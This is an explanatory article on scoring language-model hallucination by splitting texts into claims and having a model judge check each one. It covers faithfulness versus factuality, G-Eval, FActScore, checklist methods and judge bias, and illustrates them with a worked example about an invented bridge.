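# Scoring hallucination by splitting a text into claims and having a language model check each one

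## What is being scored, with a worked example

Some of what language models write in summaries and answers has no basis in the source material they were given, which researchers call hallucination. Paying people to check every summary against its source would show how often this happens, but it is slow and expensive. Since about 2023, a common substitute has been to use another language model as a judge. The judge splits the text into short statements and checks each one against the source, and a formula turns the results into a single score.

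What that score means depends on what counts as a hallucination, and researchers do not fully agree on this.

### Faithfulness and factuality

For texts that have a source, the usual starting point is the definition in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which counts a summary as hallucinated if any span of it lacks support in the source document. Paraphrases and fair inferences do not count as hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material that is in the document, while an extrinsic one adds material that is not there. In one of the paper's examples, a BBC article covered the race for London mayor without giving the year, and a model's summary placed the election in 2016. The year is correct, but it is still an extrinsic hallucination because it can't be inferred from the article.

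Faithfulness and factuality are separate properties. A claim is faithful if it agrees with the given source, even if the source is wrong. It is factual if it agrees with the world, which a checker has to establish from a reference work or the web. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If a model is asked where the Games took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is factual but unfaithful, while "Mars" is faithful but false.

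Maynez and colleagues had three annotators read each of 2,500 one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Each article had four summaries written by models and one written by the BBC's journalists. More than 70% of the models' summaries contained a hallucination, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false, so "unsupported" was a good proxy for "wrong" for those models. Models have improved a lot since, so that figure probably no longer holds. The journalists' summaries contained hallucinations at about the same rate as the models' (76.9%), because journalists add background that they know. Maynez and colleagues presumed those additions were true. A score that measures only faithfulness therefore cannot distinguish a writer who adds accurate background from one who adds errors.

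Papers still define these terms differently. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, treats "factuality hallucination" and "faithfulness hallucination" as two types of hallucination. Bang and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for conflict with the input or the training data, and they redefine "extrinsic" to mean inconsistent with the training data. Under their definitions, if a model's training data end in 2023 and it says the latest Summer Games were in Tokyo, it is out of date but not hallucinating. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also distinguishes hallucination from factuality.

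Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, propose that evaluators always state what reference they use, how much of it the model could see, and which source wins in a conflict. Their example is a model that reads a passage giving Sherlock Holmes's address and replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real one. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination, while someone testing general knowledge might not. Unlike the 2020 definition, theirs counts a claim as a hallucination only if it is false according to the reference. Claims that the reference cannot settle are "unknown" and do not count.

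### Three verdicts, four steps

A claim is a short statement, taken from the text under test, that a judge can check alone. The source is whatever the judge checks it against: a document, retrieved passages or a set of records. For each claim the judge returns one of three verdicts:

- **Supported:** the claim follows from the source.
- **Contradicted:** the claim cannot be true if the source is.
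- **Not mentioned:** the source does not settle the matter either way.

The scheme comes from natural language inference, the task of labeling whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). *RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) applied it to claims from seven models' responses, whereas several earlier systems had used only two labels. Human annotators labeled about 11,000 of these claims. They marked 25% as contradicted when the models answered from memory, 13% when the models had retrieved web documents to work from, and 6% when they had a clean document. With only two labels, contradicted claims would have been counted together with claims that nobody could check.

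The whole procedure has four steps:

1. *Extract claims.* The judge turns the text into a list of claims. This usually involves decontextualization, i.e., rewriting a claim so that it makes sense without its neighbors ("it" becomes "the bridge").
2. *Find evidence.* For a short document this step is trivial, since the judge can read all of it. For a long document, or the web, the system has to search for relevant passages first.
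3. *Give verdicts.* The judge compares each claim with the evidence.
4. *Combine them.* A rule turns the list of verdicts into one score.

A mistake in one step affects the steps after it. If the first step misses a claim, that claim never gets a verdict, and if the search in the second step fails, a supported claim can look like one the source does not mention.

### The Marlow bridge

Here is a source and a summary of it. Both texts are inventions and describe no real bridge.

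> **Source:** The Marlow bridge opened on 3 May 2019. It cost £42 million. It carries two traffic lanes and a cycle path. In 2021 it closed for nine days.
>
> **Summary:** The Marlow bridge opened in May 2019 and cost £42 million. It carries two traffic lanes and a cycle path. It closed for nine weeks in 2021 and won a design award.

The summary yields six claims:

| | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
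| 1 | The Marlow bridge opened in May 2019. | Supported |
| 2 | The Marlow bridge cost £42 million. | Supported |
| 3 | The Marlow bridge carries two traffic lanes. | Supported |
| 4 | The Marlow bridge carries a cycle path. | Supported |
| 5 | The Marlow bridge closed for nine weeks in 2021. | Contradicted |
| 6 | The Marlow bridge won a design award. | Not mentioned |

Claim 1 is vaguer than the source but follows from it. Claim 5 gets one word wrong, which overstates the closure sevenfold. Claim 6 is awkward because, if the bridge were real and had won a prize, the claim would be factual but unfaithful, like the year in the mayoral summary. If the source had the cost wrong, claim 2 would be faithful but false, and a judge given only the source would pass it.

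Four claims pass under the support rule, which requires the source to support each claim. Five pass under the contradiction rule, which requires only that the source not contradict the claim. The whole summary fails under the strict rule, which allows no bad claims.

None of this measures what the summary leaves out. A summary that said only "The Marlow bridge cost £42 million" would get a perfect score. Maynez and colleagues raised the same worry about automatic faithfulness measures, which a system can game by copying the document's first sentence.

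### Testing a metric against people

The standard way to test a metric is to have people label a set of texts, run the metric on the same texts, and compare the results. Most comparisons use rank correlation or balanced accuracy. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures how closely the metric's ordering of the texts matches the human ordering. It ranges from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the reverse order. Balanced accuracy is the average of the metric's accuracy on the good items and its accuracy on the hallucinated items.

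Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on consistent and hallucinated texts because test sets are often lopsided. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) assembled six datasets of labeled summaries in which the share of consistent ones ranged from under 7% to about 91%. On the dataset with the highest share, a metric that passed every summary would be right about 91% of the time. It would raise no false alarms (good texts flagged as hallucinated) but would miss every hallucinated text, so its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as a coin flip.

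Balanced accuracy needs yes-or-no answers, so any metric that produces a graded score needs a cut-off. Laban and colleagues used labeled examples to tune a separate cut-off for each dataset, which someone without labeled data cannot do. The human labels are also less reliable than they may seem. For one of the six datasets, crowd workers agreed so little with one another that the dataset's creators did the labeling themselves.

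### Before language-model judges

For years, the default way to score summaries was word overlap. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) measures the fraction of words, or short runs of words, in human-written reference summaries that also appear in the machine's summary. In Lin's own example, the reference is "police killed the gunman", and the sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same score on word pairs, because each shares only "the gunman" with it. A variant that looks for the longest matching sequence scores them 0.75 and 0.5, so the second sentence still gets half the maximum score despite reversing who killed whom.

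In the bridge example, suppose a reference summary contained "in 2021 it closed for nine days" and the machine wrote the same sentence with "weeks" instead of "days". Six of the seven words would match. The design award would not lower the score, because the score is the fraction of the reference's words that match and ignores extra words. The calculation also doesn't use the source. Single-word ROUGE had a rank correlation of only 0.197 with the human faithfulness labels that Maynez and colleagues collected.

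Nenkova and Passonneau's pyramid method, published the same year in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004), compares summaries by meaning rather than by wording. Annotators read several human summaries of the same material and mark "content units", none longer than a clause. Each unit's weight is the number of human summaries that express it. In the paper's Lockerbie example, all four summaries say that two Libyans were accused of the bombing, so that unit weighs 4, while the date of the indictment weighs 3. A new summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total possible for that many units. If its units weigh 4, 3 and 0, and the best available three weigh 4, 4 and 3, it scores 7/11, or about 0.64.

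These units look a lot like claims, but the method uses them to measure whether a summary picked the important content. Anything outside the pyramid weighs zero, whether it is invented or a true detail that no human summarizer included. People have to do the marking, and in the paper's data, stable scores required at least five human summaries per pyramid.

*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) presents QAGS, a method that uses question answering to check a summary against its source. QAGS generates questions from the summary, answers each one from both the summary and the source, and averages how well the answers match. On news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, its scores had a Pearson correlation (which uses the scores themselves, not just their order) of 0.55 with human judgments, compared with 0.30 for the best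 overlap measure. On one-sentence BBC summaries, its correlation was only 0.17, compared with 0.13 for the best overlap measure.

The method had two weaknesses. The answering model got 32.5% of answers from the article wrong when Wang and colleagues checked 400 of the BBC questions by hand. Answers were also still compared by word overlap. If the question is how long the Marlow bridge closed for, "nine days" and "nine weeks" share one word of two and score 0.5, even though they contradict each other. A different question-answering measure, built by Maynez and colleagues, correlated with their labels less well than ROUGE did, at 0.044. They suspected that errors compound from step to step, partly because a question written from a hallucinated summary can contain the hallucination.

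An entailment classifier did best in that comparison, at 0.431. This is a smaller model trained on natural language inference, and it outputs a probability for each of the three labels. Early attempts to use such classifiers on summaries had failed. Laban and colleagues found that this was because the classifiers were trained on pairs of sentences but were being given whole documents. In their opening example, the classifier gave a 0.91 probability that the document entailed a three-sentence summary whose last sentence had no support. When they paired each summary sentence with each document sentence, the highest scores for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The simpler of their two methods averages these scores, giving 0.67. This method is close to the four-step procedure, with sentences in place of claims. The other method learns how to weigh the full distribution of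 scores. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% across the six datasets, which was five points above the previous best and about halfway between guessing (50%) and a perfect score.

Sentences are an awkward unit to score, though. The first sentence of the bridge summary merges two sentences of the source, so no single source sentence entails it, and it may get a low score even though it is faithful. Comparing against two source sentences at a time should help, but it made almost no difference across the benchmark. The last sentence of the summary combines a wrong duration, a correct year and an unsupported award, but gets a single score.

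*FENICE* (Scirè, Ghonim and Navigli, 2024) later made the claim the unit of scoring, using a language model to extract claims and an entailment classifier to check them. Its basic score for a claim is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction, which should place the contradicted "nine weeks" claim below the unmentioned award. But the method keeps only the highest score from any source sentence. For "nine weeks", the sentence about the £42 million would score near zero because it has no bearing on the closure. That is higher than the negative score from the "nine days" sentence, so both claims would probably end up at about zero.

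## G-Eval: grading the whole summary at once

By early 2023, large language models could follow written instructions well enough to grade texts without a separate classifier. In *G-EVAL* (2023), Liu, Iter and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 read an article and a summary of it, then grade the summary, usually from 1 to 5. G-Eval gives the whole summary one grade without extracting claims, so it is a natural baseline for measuring what splitting a text into claims adds.

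### GPTScore, the forerunner

Earlier that year, Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, had used language models to score texts without asking them for a grade. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it. GPTScore gives the model an instruction, such as "Generate a fluent and grammatical summary for the following text", followed by the article, and adds up the log-probabilities of the summary's tokens:

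> GPTScore = Σ wₜ × log p(hₜ | earlier tokens, prompt)

Here hₜ is the summary's t-th token and wₜ is its weight, which Fu and colleagues kept the same for every token. The idea is that a good summary should be a more likely continuation of the prompt than a bad one. The user can score a different quality by rewriting the instruction. Fu and colleagues tried this with 19 models, ranging from 80 million to 175 billion parameters.

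The weakness for detecting hallucination is that a phrase's probability doesn't reliably show whether the source supports it. In the bridge summary, "weeks" should lose some probability because the source has "days". But a faithful phrase also loses probability if it is unusual, while a bland invention like "won a design award" may lose little.

### The procedure

G-Eval asks for the grade outright, in four steps:

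1. *Describe the task and the criterion.* A person writes this part. It tells the judge to rate one news summary on one metric and defines that metric. Each criterion gets its own prompt. The one that concerns hallucination is consistency, which Microsoft's *Evaluating the performance of LLM summarization prompts* defines as containing only statements that the source entails.
2. *Let the model write the evaluation steps.* The prompt ends with the line "Evaluation Steps:" and the model continues it with a numbered list. For coherence, the list tells the judge to find the article's main points, check whether the summary presents them clearly and in order, and assign a grade. The model writes the list before it sees any summary.
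3. *Fill in a form.* The judge receives the instructions, the steps, the article and the summary, followed by a form with a blank after the criterion's name. The form asks for scores only, with no explanation.
4. *Weight the grades.* The final score is the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability that the model gives each one:

> score = Σ p(s) × s

Liu and colleagues added the weighting to fix two problems with the raw grades. On some tasks one digit dominated, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, so the scores varied little and correlated poorly with human ratings. The models also returned whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which left many summaries tied.

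GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues had it grade each summary 20 times, randomly sampling each grade according to the model's own probabilities. They used the share of the 20 runs that gave a grade as an estimate of that grade's probability.

### Grading the bridge summary

Suppose the judge grades the Marlow bridge summary for consistency and gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to grades 2, 3 and 4. (These numbers are invented.) The score is 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.1. If a second summary got 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, it would score 2.9. Both summaries would get a 3 if the score were just the most likely grade, but the weighting ranks the first one higher.

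Sampling makes this less precise. Twenty draws might give four 2s, ten 3s and six 4s, which average exactly 3.1, but usually the shares will differ slightly from the probabilities. With these probabilities, the standard error of the average is about 0.16, and using 20 draws per summary would tie the two summaries or reverse their order about one time in five.

Even from an exact 3.1, a reader can't tell that the nine weeks and the design award are the errors, or that the other four claims are supported. A summary whose only fault was a wildly wrong cost could get the same score. The 3.1 also can't be converted into "four of six claims supported", because no rule sets how many errors make a 3.

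Like G-Eval, claim-based metrics use an off-the-shelf model as judge, give it plain-language instructions and a set answer format, and need no human-written reference summary. But the judge no longer has to weigh a summary's faults against one another. The paper introducing Ragas, an evaluation library, later compared claim splitting with a direct grade from 0 to 10.

### Results

Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval mainly on SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries of 100 news articles that people had rated from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The table gives the Spearman correlations they reported between automatic scores and those ratings. UniEval is a smaller model trained to answer questions about text quality.

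| Method | Consistency | Average of four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.160 | 0.192 |
| GPTScore, GPT-3.5 | 0.449 | 0.417 |
| UniEval | 0.446 | 0.474 |
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.386 | 0.401 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.507 | 0.514 |
| – without probabilities | 0.501 | 0.502 |
| – without evaluation steps | 0.493 | 0.500 |
| – bare request for a grade | 0.421 | 0.479 |

Both judge models are long out of date, so the comparisons between rows now matter more than the absolute scores. Much of G-Eval's lead came from GPT-4. With GPT-3.5 it fell behind UniEval, and on consistency it also fell well behind GPTScore, which used the same model.

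The weighting and the self-written steps each added little with GPT-4. The weighting helped GPT-3.5 more, raising its average from 0.346 to 0.401, perhaps because GPT-3.5 supplied its probabilities directly, while GPT-4's had to be estimated from 20 samples. GPT-4 did better without the weighting on Kendall's tau (0.446 against 0.418), a rank correlation that counts how many pairs of texts two rankings put in the same order. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties, which tau counts neither for nor against a metric.

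The table contains errors, which matter because these differences are so small. The four criterion scores for G-Eval with GPT-4 average 0.536, not the listed 0.514. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, could not reproduce the published figures even from the released code and GPT-4 responses. When Microsoft ran revised prompts on two versions of GPT-4 with different input length limits, the averages were 0.516 and 0.496. That gap is wider than the effect of removing either the weighting or the steps.

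Chiang and Lee also tested the design choices with ChatGPT as judge. The self-written steps raised the Pearson correlation for consistency from 0.328 to 0.370 but lowered it for fluency, and they often just paraphrased the criterion. The "scores only" form did more harm. When ChatGPT had to analyze the summary before grading it, the correlation for consistency rose from 0.328 to 0.537. It reached 0.473 even when the explanation came after the grade and so could not influence it. Chiang and Lee guess that a model told to explain its grade picks one that is easier to justify.

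Liu and colleagues tested hallucination more directly on the human-labeled summaries from QAGS, the question-answering method. G-Eval with GPT-4 had an average Spearman correlation of 0.611, compared with 0.575 for UniEval and 0.461 for G-Eval with GPT-3.5. Most of the lead over UniEval came from the one-sentence BBC summaries (0.537 compared with 0.488), on which QAGS itself had done badly.

The hallucination prompt in G-Eval's appendix is simpler than the four-step procedure. It consists of the source, the summary and the question "Does the summary contain factual inconsistency?" The judge should answer yes for the bridge summary, and the correct answer would still be yes if all six claims were wrong.

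### Human summaries against GPT-3.5's

Liu and colleagues worried that a language model might favor text written by language models. To check, they used a dataset in which people had compared summaries of the same news articles by freelance writers and GPT-3.5. They sorted the summaries into three groups, according to whether people preferred the human summary, preferred GPT-3.5's, or rated the two equally good. G-Eval with GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries the higher average score in all three groups, even when people preferred the human summaries.

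The gaps were small, with every average between 3.75 and 4. The scores agreed somewhat with human opinion, since human-written summaries scored higher in the group where people preferred them than in the group where people preferred GPT-3.5's.

Liu and colleagues offered two explanations. Good summaries may be hard to rank, and the people who compared these barely agreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.07. Alternatively, the judge and the writer may share criteria for a good summary, so that the judge gives higher scores to what a similar model tends to write. In that case, using the scores as a training signal could fit a model to the judge's preferences.

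The low agreement also weakens the experiment. If people's preferences were close to random, their preference for the human summary is poor evidence that it was better, and the scores for GPT-3.5's summaries may have been accurate. The experiment can't separate that possibility from bias. Researchers have since looked more closely at self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate text from its own model family.

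### G-Eval in evaluation libraries

G-Eval is now used mainly as a general-purpose tool. Several libraries for testing language-model applications include a "GEval" metric that accepts any criterion written in plain language. According to DeepEval's documentation, its *G-Eval* metric is run more than 10 million times a day.

Users of DeepEval supply either a criterion, from which the model writes its own evaluation steps, or the steps themselves. DeepEval recommends fixed steps, because a model that rewrites them on every run gives inconsistent scores. It also recommends describing what each band of the scale means if scores cluster in the middle, which suggests that one digit still tends to dominate the scores, as it did in 2023.

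What counts as a hallucination also depends on how the criterion is worded. DeepEval's example for correctness has the judge look for contradictions with an expected answer, penalize omissions heavily and tolerate vagueness. Apart from the penalty for omissions, this is close to the contradiction rule. Comet's *G-Eval* page, for its library Opik, has an example that allows no information beyond the context, which is close to the support rule. If the judge checked the bridge summary against its source, the design award could pass under DeepEval's wording but should lower the score under Comet's.

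Later tools use the probability weighting less consistently. Opik requests the 20 most likely tokens and averages the grades among them, but Comet warns that newer models, including some in the GPT-5 family, may not provide token probabilities, so scores can shift when a user switches judge models. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the weighting as optional.

### Using the whole distribution of grades

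Later experiments mostly support averaging over grades when the probabilities are available. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the average with the most likely grade on two benchmarks of human preferences between responses. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons, partly because it broke ties. With GPT-4o as judge, the most likely grades tied on 17% of the pairs in one benchmark, and the average picked the better response in 72% of those. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) still uses the weighted sum as the judge's score, including on SummEval.

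Wang and colleagues found that when a judge reasoned before grading, its probabilities concentrated around one grade and its accuracy often fell, which seems to contradict Chiang and Lee. Sampling may explain the difference. Chiang and Lee averaged 20 answers, each with its own reasoning, which preserved some of the spread, whereas Wang and colleagues read the probabilities after the judge had reasoned only once. The two studies also used different tasks.

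The choice of scale also matters, and no single scale seems to be best. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, tried five ranges, from 1–3 up to 1–100, on 30 combinations of judge and dataset, and each range came out best at least once. Their method combines the full distributions of several judges before computing an average, and weights each judge differently for each text. Across 16 test settings, the method raised the mean rank correlation by 0.039 over the strongest single judge.

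Token probabilities are also poor estimates of how often a judge is right. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge compared pairs of responses. Among the pairs where its token probabilities gave the first response an average 3% chance of being better, that response was better 31% of the time. Asking the judge to state a probability cut the average error from 0.27 to 0.12. So token probabilities may help to rank summaries, but a probability of 0.5 on grade 3 doesn't mean that a 3 is right half the time.

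### Splitting the criterion instead of the text

The judge can also give more detail than a single grade if the criterion is split into questions about the whole text. For the bridge summary, the questions might be "Does every date, duration and price match the source?" and "Does the summary avoid adding information?" The answer to both is no, which shows what kinds of error to look for but not which claims contain them.

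CheckEval scores a text by the share of yes answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, as described in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025). *AutoChecklist* (2026) brings ten published checklist methods into one library. Checklists may not always help. Furuhashi and colleagues used them only where a judge's repeated grades disagreed. This often helped when the judge compared two responses, but made no significant difference when the judge graded one response at a time.

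Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had a language model break faithfulness down into a list of questions and answer each one on a scale of 1 to 10. A small neural network, trained on human labels for English texts, then turned the answers into a verdict. On answers in four other languages, this method reached a balanced accuracy of 81.6%, compared with 76.7% for a direct verdict and 77.5% for CheckEval. Most of that gain came from the human labels, since accuracy was only 77.2% when the language model combined the answers itself, with no training. On news summaries in eight languages, the questions accounted for more of the gain, with 74.9% for the trained version, 74.3% for the untrained one and 70.1% for a direct verdict.

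More questions can also make a judge worse. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared a direct verdict with checklists on which a response had to pass every question, which is the strict rule applied to questions instead of claims. It used 160 responses from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people have marked hallucinations. The last column is derived from the other two.

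| Judge's task | Faithful responses passed | Hallucinated responses caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 80.6% | 88.1% | 84% |
| 3 questions | 77.5% | 92.5% | 85% |
| 6 questions | 55.6% | 96.2% | 76% |
| 10 questions | 41.2% | 95.0% | 68% |

Each added question is another chance for a good response to fail. If ten questions each wrongly fail 5% of good responses, independently of one another, only about 60% of good responses pass all ten. Some of the questions here had much higher error rates. One allowed no inference beyond what the source directly supports, and it failed more than half of the faithful responses on question-answering tasks. Answering from several passages takes some light inference, which the human annotators had accepted.

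When the judge read the same ten questions as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75% of the faithful responses. Because the criteria were the same, Asgari and colleagues attribute most of the false alarms to the rule that a response must pass every question. Requiring every claim in a text to pass carries the same risk, which grows with length because a longer text contains more claims for the judge to get wrong.

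## FActScore: counting supported facts in biographies

A metric can report the share of a text's claims that are supported, rather than failing the whole text for one unsupported claim. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) did this for short biographies written by language models. It split each biography into claims, called atomic facts, and counted how many Wikipedia supported. Most later systems for checking long answers follow the same pattern.

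FActScore checks claims rather than sentences because many sentences are only partly right. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. Earlier researchers had either added a "partly supported" label, which annotators tend to interpret differently, or counted a whole sentence as unsupported if any part of it was. In the paper's opening example, Wikipedia supports two-thirds of the claims in one biography and a tenth of those in another, but the second method gives both biographies a zero.

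### The formula

The score of a single response y is

> f(y) = claims in y that the source supports ÷ all claims in y

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers, so refusals don't count. FActScore uses the support rule, so the bridge summary scores 4/6, or 67%.

Each response has equal weight in the average, however long it is. If a model wrote the bridge summary and a one-line summary, "The Marlow bridge cost £42 million", its FActScore would be 83%, the average of 67% and 100%. Across both summaries, though, the source supports five of the seven claims, or 71%.

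The formula rests on three assumptions:

- Nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim.
- All claims are equally important.
- The source doesn't contradict or repeat itself.

Min and colleagues picked biographies and Wikipedia because they come reasonably close to meeting these conditions. Annotators still sometimes disagreed about whether Wikipedia supported a claim, and about 70% of those disagreements were debatable cases rather than mistakes. One debatable case was the claim that Gerhard Fischer is an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia article describes him as one, but he is known for the metal detector, which Alexander Graham Bell had invented decades earlier.

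### The human study

Min and colleagues sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from the famous to the obscure, and asked OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT for a biography of each. They also asked PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers. InstructGPT drafted a list of the claims in each biography, and annotators corrected it. Professional fact-checkers then labeled each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the request. This cost about $4 per biography. Where two people labeled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the system.

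| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Claims per answer | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |

These results are for models from early 2023, and current models do far better. ChatGPT's score fell from about 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems also made more errors toward the end of a biography than at the start.

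PerplexityAI's score of 71.5 seems low for a system that could have copied Wikipedia. One reason is that irrelevant claims count as failures. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person, and fact-checkers marked more of its claims irrelevant (14.8%) than unsupported (11.1%). Without irrelevant claims, its score would be about 85, compared with about 65 for ChatGPT and 49 for InstructGPT.

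### The automatic version

Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which InstructGPT extracts the claims and a judge model answers "True or False?" for each one. They tested several ways of giving the verdict, including these:

- **No source:** the judge sees only the claim and has to rely on what it remembers.
- **Retrieval:** the system finds five passages on the person's Wikipedia page and puts them in front of the claim.
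- **Retrieval plus a second check:** another model hides each word of the claim in turn and uses Wikipedia text to estimate how likely that word is. The claim passes only if the judge answers "True" and the average likelihood is above a cut-off.

The table shows how many percentage points each automatic score was above or below the human score. The LLaMA judge is a small version of Meta's open model, trained to follow instructions.

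| Judge and method | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, no source | +7.1 | −7.8 | −34.7 |
| LLaMA, retrieval | +14.1 | +17.1 | +0.1 |
| LLaMA, retrieval plus second check | −1.4 | +0.4 | −9.9 |
| ChatGPT, no source | +39.6 | +31.7 | +3.3 |
| ChatGPT, retrieval | +5.1 | +6.8 | +0.8 |
| ChatGPT, retrieval plus second check | −5.2 | −4.7 | −8.7 |

The paper's abstract gives an error rate below 2%, but achieving that takes one variant for InstructGPT and ChatGPT and a different one for PerplexityAI. Someone scoring a new model without human labels can't know which to use. Min and colleagues advise running both LLaMA with the second check and ChatGPT with retrieval, and reporting how well their scores correlate. On 6,500 new biographies, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand, the correlation across 12 models and a set of human-written biographies was 0.99.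 This is good evidence that the two variants rank models alike, but it doesn't show that either variant's scores are accurate.

When ChatGPT was the judge, it erred mostly by accepting claims that Wikipedia did not support. Min and colleagues examined 30 of the errors it made with retrieval, and in 70% of them the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim. The LLaMA judge could err even with good evidence. It accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although a passage described him as a Canadian architect. The second check caught this error.

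### A right score from wrong verdicts

An automatic score can match the human score even when many of the judge's verdicts are wrong. Suppose a set of biographies contains 100 claims, of which 58 are true. The judge rejects 10 of the true claims and accepts 10 of the false ones. It therefore accepts 58 claims in total and reports the correct score of 58, although only 80 of its 100 verdicts are correct.

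In the FActScore experiments, the judge with the more accurate overall score was also worse at finding individual unsupported claims. On ChatGPT's biographies, LLaMA with the second check was only 0.4 points off the human score, while ChatGPT with retrieval was 6.8 points off. But ChatGPT had the higher F1 for finding unsupported claims, at 80.2 compared with 70.5 for LLaMA. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of unsupported claims that get flagged. LLaMA's false alarms and misses roughly canceled out, so it flagged about the right number of claims, but its F1 means that roughly three in ten of its flags were wrong and that it missed about three in ten of the unsupported claims. ChatGPT made fewer errors, but they were mostly in one direction, which moved its overall score further from the human one.

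This may be fine for comparing models, but it is a serious problem for a product that highlights doubtful claims for its users. In the 100-claim example, the user would see 42 flags, 10 of them on true claims. If they deleted everything flagged, they would lose those 10 true claims and keep 10 false ones.

Agreement on individual claims can also be lower than the error table suggests. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had three people check 786 claims from the biography task using the whole web. FActScore's automatic verdicts agreed with the majority only 70% of the time. Zhao and colleagues mainly blame its reliance on a single Wikipedia page. For example, the page on the actor Lanny Flaherty doesn't list the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, but the film's own page does. SAFE, a later system that runs Google searches for each claim,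 agreed with people 84% of the time.

Nor can anyone count on errors canceling for the next model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the relevant formula for judges that mark whole answers right or wrong, and the arithmetic is the same for claims:

> reported share = true share × pass rate for good claims + (1 − true share) × pass rate for bad claims

The judge in the example passes 48 of 58 true claims (83%) and 10 of 42 false ones (24%). If the judge had the same pass rates on a better model, with 90% of its claims true, it would report 0.90 × 0.83 + 0.10 × 0.24, or about 77%. The better model would appear to lead by 19 points when the actual difference is 32.

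Anyone who knows the two pass rates can reverse the calculation: (0.77 − 0.24) ÷ (0.83 − 0.24) gives 0.90 again. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the rates from a human-labeled sample and publishing the corrected score with a confidence interval.

The judge's pass rates can differ between models, however. In Fiedler's tests on biology questions, two judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Qwen 2.5 than from Gemma 3. A correction that used the same rates for both models ranked the less accurate one higher, with high confidence. So each model probably needs its own labeled sample, at least until someone shows that the judge's rates are stable across models. The extra labeling removes some of the savings from using a judge.

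### Saying little

FActScore measures only precision, the share of a model's claims that are correct. Min and colleagues illustrate this limit with a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate throughout but never explains how she came to the throne after being excluded from the succession.

Precision also tends to be higher in short answers. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of the same 183 people at different lengths. By their automatic measure, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. Their experiments suggest that a model uses up its most reliable information first, then turns to less reliable details. A model can therefore raise its score just by stopping early.

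Min and colleagues recommend reporting the share of prompts answered and the average number of claims alongside the score. In their larger comparison, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 refused less often and made 61 claims per biography, compared with ChatGPT's 37. The released code also includes a length penalty, which by default lowers the score of any answer with fewer than ten claims, according to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. The penalty would apply to the bridge summary. The SAFE paper adds a recall term to the score.

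The number of claims in a response still matters for recent models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because it made more claims in each one.

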